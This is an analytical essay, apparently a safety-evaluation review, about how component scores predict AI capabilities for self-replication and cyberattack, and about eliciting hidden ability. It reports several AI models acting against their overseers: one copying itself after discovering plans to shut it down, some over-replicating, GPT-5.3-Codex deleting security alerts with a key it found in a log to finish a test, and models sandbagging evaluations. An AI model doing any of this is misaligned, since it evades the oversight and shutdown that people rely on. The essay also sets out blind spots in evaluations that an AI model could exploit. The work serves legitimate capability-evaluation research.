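AISI's argument from failure depends on each component being necessary for replication. The list of components can be incomplete, because an ability that AISI overlooked would only be one more thing a model could fail at. Completeness matters when arguing that a model with perfect scores could replicate.

The later tests show that some of the components are not always necessary. The identity check was the clearest failure in April 2025, but an agent that breaks into computers doesn't have to rent them, so it needs neither the check nor the money. A human accomplice could also pass the check, and AISI described the failure as a barrier for models without human help. A model whose weights are public doesn't have to extract them from a guarded system. A fault tree can represent these alternatives, but a model's failure on one branch is weak evidence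 that it can't self-replicate unless the other branches are blocked too.

Self-replication always requires setting up a working copy. RepliBench found in 2025 that models were weak at this, which supported AISI's conclusion better than the failed identity check did. The end-to-end tests of 2026 suggest that this weakness has become a much less dependable protection, at least when the target computers are large enough and poorly defended. However, those tests measured only whether copies ran, not whether they could survive for long while people tried to remove them.

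The list is also incomplete because it covers only what a model can do. A capable model can still fail to replicate if the device has too little memory or runs the model too slowly, or if a copy creates too much network traffic.

Testing whether a model can replicate also doesn't show whether it is willing to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a September 2025 study of more than 20 AI agents under realistic working pressures, reports that Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully every time they were tested for it, but differed greatly in how often they made more copies than they should. By December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues did report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, but in a scenario built so that the system would discover that people intended to shut it down.

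## What scores on the parts say about the whole

Evaluators who test hacking, laboratory work or self-replication in pieces measure how often a model succeeds at each step and want to estimate how often it would complete the whole task. The step scores alone are usually consistent with a wide range of estimates.

### The range that step scores allow

Suppose a task needs two steps, and over 100 runs a model gets the first right 90 times and the second right 80 times. If all 10 runs with a mistake in the first step also have one in the second, the model completes the task 80 times. If no run has mistakes in both steps, 30 runs fail and 70 succeed. If mistakes in the two steps are independent, about 72 runs succeed, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

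The same reasoning works for any number of steps. If a task needs n steps and a model succeeds at them with rates p₁ to pₙ, its success rate P on the whole task satisfies

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest p.

If the steps are independent, P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The table applies both formulas to a 32-step task, the same length as AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones.

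| Success rate at every step | Lowest possible for the whole | If steps are independent | Highest possible for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 19% | 95% |
| 98% | 36% | 52% | 98% |
| 99% | 68% | 72% | 99% |

A model that scores 95% per step on a 32-step task makes an average of 1.6 mistakes per run. If every run contains at least one mistake, the model never finishes the task. With the same step scores, it could finish 95% of the time if all the mistakes fall in one run in 20, perhaps because the model misunderstands the goal in those runs and gets every step wrong. For a task of this length, the average step score guarantees that the model finishes some runs only when it is above about 97%.

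An average can also hide a step that blocks the whole task. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps and 10% of the time at the last one, its average is 96%, but it can complete at most 10% of its runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts at another AISI range, but never finished it. It finished The Last Ones, which AISI considers about as difficult overall, in seven of ten attempts.

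### Steady gains that look like a jump

Suppose each new model halves the error rate at every step, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the steps are independent, the success rate on the 32-step task rises from 0.08% to 3%, then 19%, then 44%. An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts will almost certainly see no completions from the first model and probably none from the second. The third has an 88% chance of completing the task at least once. The evaluator might report that the ability appeared suddenly, although the average number of correct steps rose gradually, from 25.6 to 28.8, then 30.4, then 31.2.

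Sinha and colleagues turn the product formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, although the model could handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can create the illusion that progress is slowing.

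Single-step scores can conceal large differences in performance on long tasks. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested models that reason in writing to find the longest list of numbers each could look up and add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would need to be about 99.99% reliable at each step and Gemini about 99.8%. Few single-step evaluations are large enough to detect that difference.

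A sudden rise in scores on the whole task can also come from a real jump in one ability. A model that learns the one step that was blocking it will go from never finishing the task to finishing it often, even if it improves at nothing else. An evaluator can check for this by scoring each step as the model attempts the full task, in addition to recording whether it finishes.

### What changes inside a task

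Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact success rate for the whole task, even if the steps aren't independent, provided evaluators measure each step only in runs where the model has completed all the earlier steps and is continuing from its own work. In tests of isolated steps, the evaluator instead supplies a clean starting point and tells the model what to do next.

Hacking exercises typically help the model by telling it which program to analyse for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, analyse it and then attack the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without being given the addresses. A list of the attack's components would have left out part of the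 difficulty if it included analysing the program but not realising that it needed analysis.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In a version of the addition task where models received one number at a time and could not reason before answering, the best model, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first number, but the share of its runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant success rate would have to be about 95% per turn to produce that fall.

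Sinha and colleagues found two causes of the decline by editing the record of the models' earlier answers. When they corrected every answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record caused part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further with each increase in the number of errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes by making another. Length mostly stopped affecting models with more than 200 billion parameters, but earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

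Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The leading models of 2026 also reason in writing, so it is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in this experiment. But even when a model reasons, one step can affect the next in other ways. A model can recalculate a sum without relying on its earlier answers, but if it has written a faulty function or locked itself out of an account, it has to deal with the result.

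### Retries and other routes

The product formula can also underestimate success on the whole task, because it leaves out the chance to correct mistakes. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete a 32-step task 3% of the time. If it could notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate would rise to 99% per step and 72% for the whole task.

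That calculation depends on the model recognising its mistake and being able to undo it. The attempts also have to be independent. A model that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again.

Other routes to the goal have a similar effect. A model with two independent ways to complete a task, each with a 19% chance of success, will succeed 34% of the time if it can try both. In one test of exploit writing, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a description of a known flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but recalled a different one and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI counts this as a sign that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score on the test. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, as long as the target still had it.

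A test of the assigned component would record a failure there, even though the model reached the goal. This is also why the upper limit in the formula holds only for steps that the task requires. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tasks and 59% on its complete scenarios. If every scenario required evasion as difficult as in the separate tasks, the scenario score could not have exceeded 52%. So some scenarios can be completed without evasion, or with easier evasion than the separate tasks require.

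### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Many tasks have no natural list of steps, so researchers often measure their length in human time, as they do for time horizons. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple rule for such tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

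P(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Ord based this on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software. The rule fitted them about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. It also suggested an explanation, that long tasks consist of many smaller ones and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. But the rule predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at between a quarter and a sixth of the half-life. Ord thought the data were too noisy to reject the rule because of this mismatch.

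Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, replacing t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^κ so that the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls when κ is lower. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Values between about 0.63 and 0.82 would also account for METR's ratio of a quarter to a sixth. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

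The choice of curve matters most for tasks much longer than an agent can usually complete, as the table shows for a κ of 0.7.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the half-life | 93% | 87% |
| Equal to the half-life | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the half-life | 25% | 32% |
| Ten times the half-life | 0.1% | 3% |

An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at the longest task would probably never succeed if the failure rate were constant, but would probably succeed several times if it fell.

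An agent's failure rate can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if the agent does not get more reliable during a task. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one. If half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, it will complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 34% of two-hour tasks and 26% of three-hour tasks. With a 50% chance per hour on every task, it would complete 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The mix of tasks makes the failure rate seem to fall with length, although the rate is constant within each task. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025.

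*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that many curves of the kind researchers have fitted are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not show which is happening. Running the same task repeatedly can help, because the results show how much tasks differ from one another. In the example above, an agent that attempts each one-hour task twice will succeed both times on 34% of them, which is also the share of two-hour tasks it completes in one attempt. The two figures always match if the failure rate is constant within tasks, and the two-hour figure is lower if the rate rises as the agent works.

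Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In an older set of records, the results suggested a rising rate for all five of the best models. The newer records are less clear. They suggested a rising rate for three of the five leading models that allowed the most careful comparison, but for none of ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those with estimated times.

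These results rest on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a task takes humans. So Ord probably changed his mind too early in 2026, at least about what happens during a task. The falling curve may still be a better summary of success rates across a mixed set of tasks.

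Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs across a range of models and task lengths. A constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, the model did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. An evaluator who tested such a model only on shorter tasks would have no warning of the drop.

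### Estimating success from partial runs

When a model almost never completes a task, direct testing reveals little. If its true success rate is 1 in 400, an evaluator would probably see no successes in 100 runs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low rates.

One method divides the task into milestones. Evaluators start the model from the correct state at each milestone, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the results. If the model succeeds 30% of the time at each of five stages, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. Twenty attempts at each stage would be enough for a rough estimate, although small errors at each stage could compound into a large error in the product.

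The other method uses human experts. At each point where the model struggles, it proposes several actions and an expert chooses the best. Evaluators then estimate how likely the model was to succeed without the expert. Their estimate can easily be too low. Suppose an expert chooses one of ten proposed actions at each of eight points. If the evaluators assume that the model would have chosen correctly one time in ten, they estimate a success rate of 1 in 100 million. But if half the proposed actions at each point would have worked, the true rate is 1 in 256.

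Højmark and colleagues analysed both methods later in 2024 and found that they tend to underestimate success, the expert method more severely. Milestones can lead to underestimates because they fix the route in advance, so a model that would have skipped a milestone or solved the problem differently gets no credit for it. Overestimates are also possible, since a model that starts from an expert's tidy work doesn't have to cope with its own earlier mistakes. Evaluators who want to use milestones to argue that a model is safe should therefore check the method on easier tasks, where they can measure the success rate on the whole task directly.

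Quantitative risk models from 2025 and 2026 apply similar arithmetic to real attacks. They break an attack into steps, use benchmark scores to estimate how likely a model is to succeed or help at each step, and combine the estimates into an overall risk. Converting scores into probabilities is the weak point because, as with RepliBench, very different models can have the same average score. A second attempt at each exercise would raise a score of 80% to 96% if the model solves every exercise four times out of five, but would not change it if the model always fails the same fifth.

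Combining the steps also compounds the uncertainty about each one. If a model's success rate at each of ten steps is somewhere between 80% and 95%, its overall success rate is between 11% and 60%, even if the steps are independent. Risk models are more useful for finding the step that matters most. Raising the success rate of one step from 20% to 80% makes the whole attack four times as likely to succeed, while raising another from 90% to 99% makes it only a tenth more likely. A developer can use this to decide which abilities to watch and where to put safeguards.

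### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular tests the whole more directly. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes three levels of evaluation: a single skill, a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a complete attack with several possible routes. To build a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents, works out which actions depended on which others, and sets up a new network where a model faces similar choices. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so models can't learn them in training.

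Irregular argues that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Tests of single tasks hide these failures, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Irregular draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, that such tests "underestimate operational risk."

Irregular's own results show how large the overestimate can be.

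| Model | Network attack tasks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion tasks | Complete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios, although anyone judging it by its results on single tasks would have expected it to complete some. Irregular changed some of the tasks and the software around the models between rounds of testing, so differences of a few points between rounds mean little. When Irregular retested GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison with Astra, most of Sol's scores were a few points lower than before.

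Tests of single tasks can underestimate risk in other ways. They may leave out a useful skill, such as combining several minor flaws into a serious attack. They may record a failure at a step that an attacker could avoid or a person could do instead. They can miss progress once models reach the maximum score. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the network score stayed at 100% and the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose by 8 points, while success on complete scenarios more than doubled. The single-task scores understated this improvement, although they had overstated what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

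Irregular has also developed a way to score how difficult a scenario is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale that runs from 0 to 10 in most cases, based on the skill a person would need. Before testing any model, evaluators divide the scenario into steps and score each for five abilities, such as gathering information and avoiding detection. They combine the scores with the formula

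S = ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)).

Each extra point represents a little under three times the difficulty, so the hardest step largely determines the combined score. Two steps that each score 3.0 combine to 3.7. Irregular then adds as many as two points for the planning needed to coordinate the whole operation.

In a worked example based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scored 3.4 (easy), while the whole operation scored 5.4 (medium). Planning added about 0.8 points, and most of the rest of the increase came from the number of steps. On this scale, a series of easy steps can make a harder task, and a scenario never scores lower than its hardest step.

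A SOLVE+ score doesn't give a model's chance of success, because steps that are hard for people may be easy for models, and a single scale can't show whether a model's particular weaknesses will matter. Irregular calls the two-point limit for planning its current best estimate. Comparing the scores with how often models complete the scenarios would show whether planning should get more weight for AI than for people.

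### When a failed part rules out the whole

A model's failure at one component shows that it can't do the whole task only if the task requires that component, nothing else can replace it, and the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. For a model that could break into computers instead of renting them, the identity check in RepliBench did not meet the first two conditions, though it may have met the third.

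An incident during OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily evaluators can overlook a way for a model to succeed without the component skill they mean to test. In one scenario, the model had to avoid setting off too many security alerts. It set off enough to be locked out of the final step, but then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI removed the key, the model failed. The model was poor at avoiding alerts, but it didn't need that skill to complete the attack while the key was available.

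Success at every component doesn't prove that a model can do the whole task, because the evaluators have not tested whether it can connect the parts. The standard for a pass can also be lenient, as it was in RepliBench. In its own tests, OpenAI gave models 16 attempts at each simulated attack and recorded a pass if any attempt succeeded, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass 81% of the time.

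### How OpenAI combines its tests

In February 2026, OpenAI used three component tests to decide whether a model had reached its High level for cybersecurity: a set of hacking exercises, a test of how consistently the model could attack web applications, and a set of simulated networks. OpenAI called strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below that level because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, although it failed three of the 15 simulated attacks. OpenAI treated it as High because the company could no longer rule that level out.

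OpenAI used the pass cautiously, applying stronger safeguards without claiming that the scores proved the model could carry out a serious attack. The model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's evaluation, which suggests that it may well have been below the threshold.

The claim that all three tests are necessary is harder to defend. A model meets OpenAI's definition of High if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. A model could in principle do the second without being able to attack a whole network. OpenAI argues that every severe past incident it studied, by either route, required all three skills. But people carried out most of the attacks on record, and a model might succeed with a different mix of abilities. The web test is also narrow, so a model could do badly on it and still be good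 at finding flaws in browsers or operating systems.

OpenAI supports its rule by listing what the tests leave out, such as active defenders and the clutter of a real network. Those gaps are good reasons to doubt that passing the tests is sufficient, but not to think that it is necessary.

By July, OpenAI had changed the rule for GPT-5.6. It listed only the hacking exercises and the web test under the High level, and no longer described them as necessary but not sufficient. It had also replaced the exercises with 63 harder ones, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found promising flaws but did not produce a complete working attack.

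OpenAI then applied the same conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they scored lower than Sol on tests such as the hacking exercises. This inference is reasonable for weaker models of the same family, but it would be risky as a general rule. In the tests of joined program functions, for example, Sol beat Kimi K3 on single functions but lost to it on chains of three.

In September, OpenAI retired both tests for the High level because models were scoring close to the maximum. It judged Astra against the Critical level using newer benchmarks and work by experts. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, so OpenAI would have to rule out both to classify a model below it.

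The experts who supervised Astra's attacks on a protected browser and operating system could not suggest ideas or steer the research. In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, a problem Astra might not have noticed alone. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, without telling it how, and this took another 12 hours.

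OpenAI treats biology differently. It ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological threat, and Astra passed three. On the fourth, in which a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. Under a rule like the one for cybersecurity in February, that failure would have kept Astra below the High level. OpenAI classified Astra as High as a precaution, and said that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

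OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers when it compares biology scores with its thresholds. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. The adjusted score is probably too high, because Astra would not have answered every refused question correctly. But a refusal is weak evidence about ability, and someone who got around the safeguards might get an answer. OpenAI avoids using refusals as evidence that Astra lacks a component by counting them as correct.

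## Getting a model to combine what it has

A model that fails a test may pass it after someone changes its prompt, its training or the software around it. Attackers can make many of the same changes, so evaluators need to know how much ability a model can have and still fail a test.

| Change | Reported gain | Same model before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | GPT-4o's score on two-hop questions rose from 7.6% to 92.8% | Yes |
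| Filler tokens | Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60% | Yes |
| Larger token budget | The best models' 80% time horizon in hacking rose from about 2 to 14 hours | Yes, though the scaffold also changed |
| Agents in place of chatbots | Almost nobody using a chatbot finished the harder attacks in eight hours, while an agent finished each in under one | No |
| Training on combined questions | Qwen2.5's score on six-fact questions rose from 21% to 40% | Same starting model, with further training |

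Written reasoning and filler tokens give the clearest evidence of latent ability, because they leave the model unchanged. The comparison of agents with chatbots is weaker evidence, because the models differed too. Training is the hardest change to interpret, because it may teach the model something new.

### Rewarding combinations

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, often raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%. But models that had mastered two skills still usually failed problems that required both.

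Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that this kind of training gave models no incentive to learn to combine skills, because it rewarded only single skills. To test this, they wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another adds a reversed copy of the string to the end, so applying it to "tihes" gives "tihessehit".

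The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They showed it the function's definition, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definition removed, so that it had to recall what the function did. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another, rewarding the model only when the final string was correct. The test problems used functions that the model had never practised combining.

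| Training after the model learned the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although the training never combined more than two. On three-function problems, more than half of the original model's answers dealt with only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After the training, no answers dealt with only one function, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying an individual function.

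The model still did worse on long chains than its score on pairs would suggest. If it were equally reliable on every function and its errors were independent, 64% on pairs would imply 80% on each function and 51% on chains of three. Some of the shortfall may arise because several functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

Practice at combining skills also helped on a different task. In Countdown, a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks scored about 17% on three-number problems, and 35% after it practised combining string functions. A model that had practised the same combinations without learning the Countdown basics failed completely. The practice taught something general about combining skills, but it could not replace missing ones.

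### Does training create the ability or reveal it?

Many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an influential result from Yue and colleagues. Models trained this way did much better than the original models on a single attempt, but the originals often caught up when both had many attempts. This suggests the training mostly made models more reliable at reaching solutions they could already find.

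Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on their easy problems, but on hard ones, the lead of the model trained on combinations grew with more attempts. On problems combining five functions, it led by about 4 percentage points when each model had one attempt and by about 25 points when each had roughly 1,000. They argue that earlier studies used problems the original models could already solve, which left little for the training to add.

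Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, describe their results as "in tension" with those of Yuan and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, and not at all if it had included only separate problems.

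*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a similar result with short programs that edit grids. Reinforcement learning after training on single operations produced no successful two-step programs. Ma and Anand also found that many programs that appear to combine operations can be replaced by simpler ones. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of two-step problems within 64 attempts when its training examples had no such shortcut, but only 0.6% when the training programs could be simplified.

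Qu's own experiment explains much of the disagreement. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647 into 66472, and the other adds three to the first digit, turning 66472 into 96472. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly. Qu then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that combined the two operations, and no model solved any of the problems.

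After identical reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still scored zero, while Google's Gemma 3 1B solved 48% of the problems on average. The training records showed that Gemma had occasionally succeeded on the practice problems before the training, solving 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. This gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce, while the Qwen models had none. When Qu first gave 100 examples of combined problems to Qwen3-1.7B, its score rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

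The model that Yuan and colleagues used could already solve some two-function problems given enough attempts, so it was probably in the same position as Gemma. On this account, reinforcement learning can turn a rare success into a dependable skill and extend it to longer chains, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Qu's models were tiny and the tasks artificial, so this account explains these experiments well but has not been established for large models.

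Agents that use tools may have more room to learn. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities only when something else, such as search or new information, lets the model reach solutions it could not before. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent scored higher with two attempts after training than with sixteen before. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 two-hop questions. After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve five new questions but could no longer solve one it had solved before, a difference that could easily be chance. Their comparison with training on expert solutions is firmer. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the agent trained on expert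 solutions never did, while the reverse was true of only one.

An evaluator doesn't need to settle much of this dispute, because an attacker who can train a model doesn't care whether the ability is new. The practical question is how much training it takes. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at Qu's test problems, which would normally suggest a success rate below about 0.03%, but a run of 150 training updates then raised it to 48%. A test with many attempts but no training would have missed nearly all of that potential.

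Testing a component separately can also wrongly suggest that a model lacks it. Some of Qu's models had learned to add three to the first digit, but only as part of longer sequences. They almost always failed when asked to do just that step, yet they did it correctly in a few complete solutions, and after reinforcement learning they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems.

The choice of practice problems also matters. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of operations, but training on sequences improved both. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems joined in pairs scored 69% on problems joined in threes,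 compared with 40% when trained on single problems. An evaluator who trains a model only on the individual steps of a dangerous task may therefore still underestimate the model's ability to do the whole task.

Training on the whole task requires a way to grade thousands of attempts. Software can do that for many hacking tasks, but checking a laboratory procedure may take skilled staff weeks. So both evaluators and attackers will find this method much easier to use in cybersecurity than in laboratory biology.

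### A million steps, one at a time

A scaffold can also help without changing the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and then their success rate fell to zero.

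Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't designed for long reasoning. Their software called the model afresh for every move and gave it only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, so there was no long record of earlier work to cause errors.

The software also took a vote on each move. It asked the model for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the right answer has a single wrong rival, the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right one is

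1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, roughly the reliability that Meyerson and colleagues saw, has essentially no chance of completing a million moves without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Most moves then need only three answers, so the task costs about three times as much as a single unchecked run.

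Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one at every step. If a model tends to repeat the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. To reduce this risk, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were often signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every move has one correct answer under the chosen strategy, the software can compare answers exactly, and it makes no move until the vote is over. In a network attack, several commands might be sensible, and a model often has to run one to find out whether it works. The method also can't supply a missing skill. But it shows that failure on a long task may be weak evidence about a model's ability to do each step, and that a simple scaffold can sometimes remove the problem.

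The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The models often suggested the same strategy on their own, so GPT-4.1 mini might have succeeded with less help, but the experiment did not test that.

### Fine-tuning as a check

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

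Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

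Poor examples worked much less well. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their true ability. This is a serious problem for testing models that are more capable at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a very weak model, rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Qu's Qwen models failed to improve for the same reason.

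These experiments offer only limited reassurance about composition failures. A locked model has already learned the whole task, and fine-tuning only has to switch that behaviour back on, whereas a model with a composition failure may never have combined the parts. Greenblatt and colleagues included a task in which small models applied several functions in a row, but they hid half of the functions, not the ability to combine them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a single demonstration will be enough for a model that has never completed the task.

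A model that deliberately underperforms can look as if it is failing to combine its skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training on one correct demonstration consistently restored full performance in models built to underperform, while better prompts did not do so reliably. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

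That side effect is useful for judging what a model could do, though, because the evaluator wants the higher score whatever its cause. The amount of training gives a clue to the cause. One demonstration can show a model the expected format or approach, but it can't teach much virology. If a score rises only after thousands of worked examples, the examples may have supplied the missing knowledge.

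### Whose ability did the test measure?

Help from an evaluator can reveal a model's ability or replace it. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can translate French words into English. Telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary supplies the ability the test is meant to measure. Giving a model a plan can have the same effect when the test is whether it can combine steps.

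Qu proposes a handoff curve to measure how much the help contributes. Evaluators give the model the first step of a correct solution, then the first two, and so on, and record how often it finishes from each point. If a model almost never completes a task alone but usually does when given the first two steps, the difficulty probably lies in those steps.

Supplying steps will raise a model's success rate even if it has no special difficulty combining them, because it has fewer steps to get wrong. A model with an independent 80% chance at each of five steps would succeed 33% of the time alone, 41% after receiving one step and 51% after two. Evaluators should therefore look for a rise well above what the success rates of the individual steps predict.

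How much help evaluators should give a model depends on the threat. If the concern is a model acting alone, it has to produce the plan itself. Evaluators can give it a general scaffold and public documents it could find, but not a list of steps written for the task. By that standard, the Towers of Hanoi result is evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one. In a fairer test, the model would write the strategy and divide the task before the software ran the votes.

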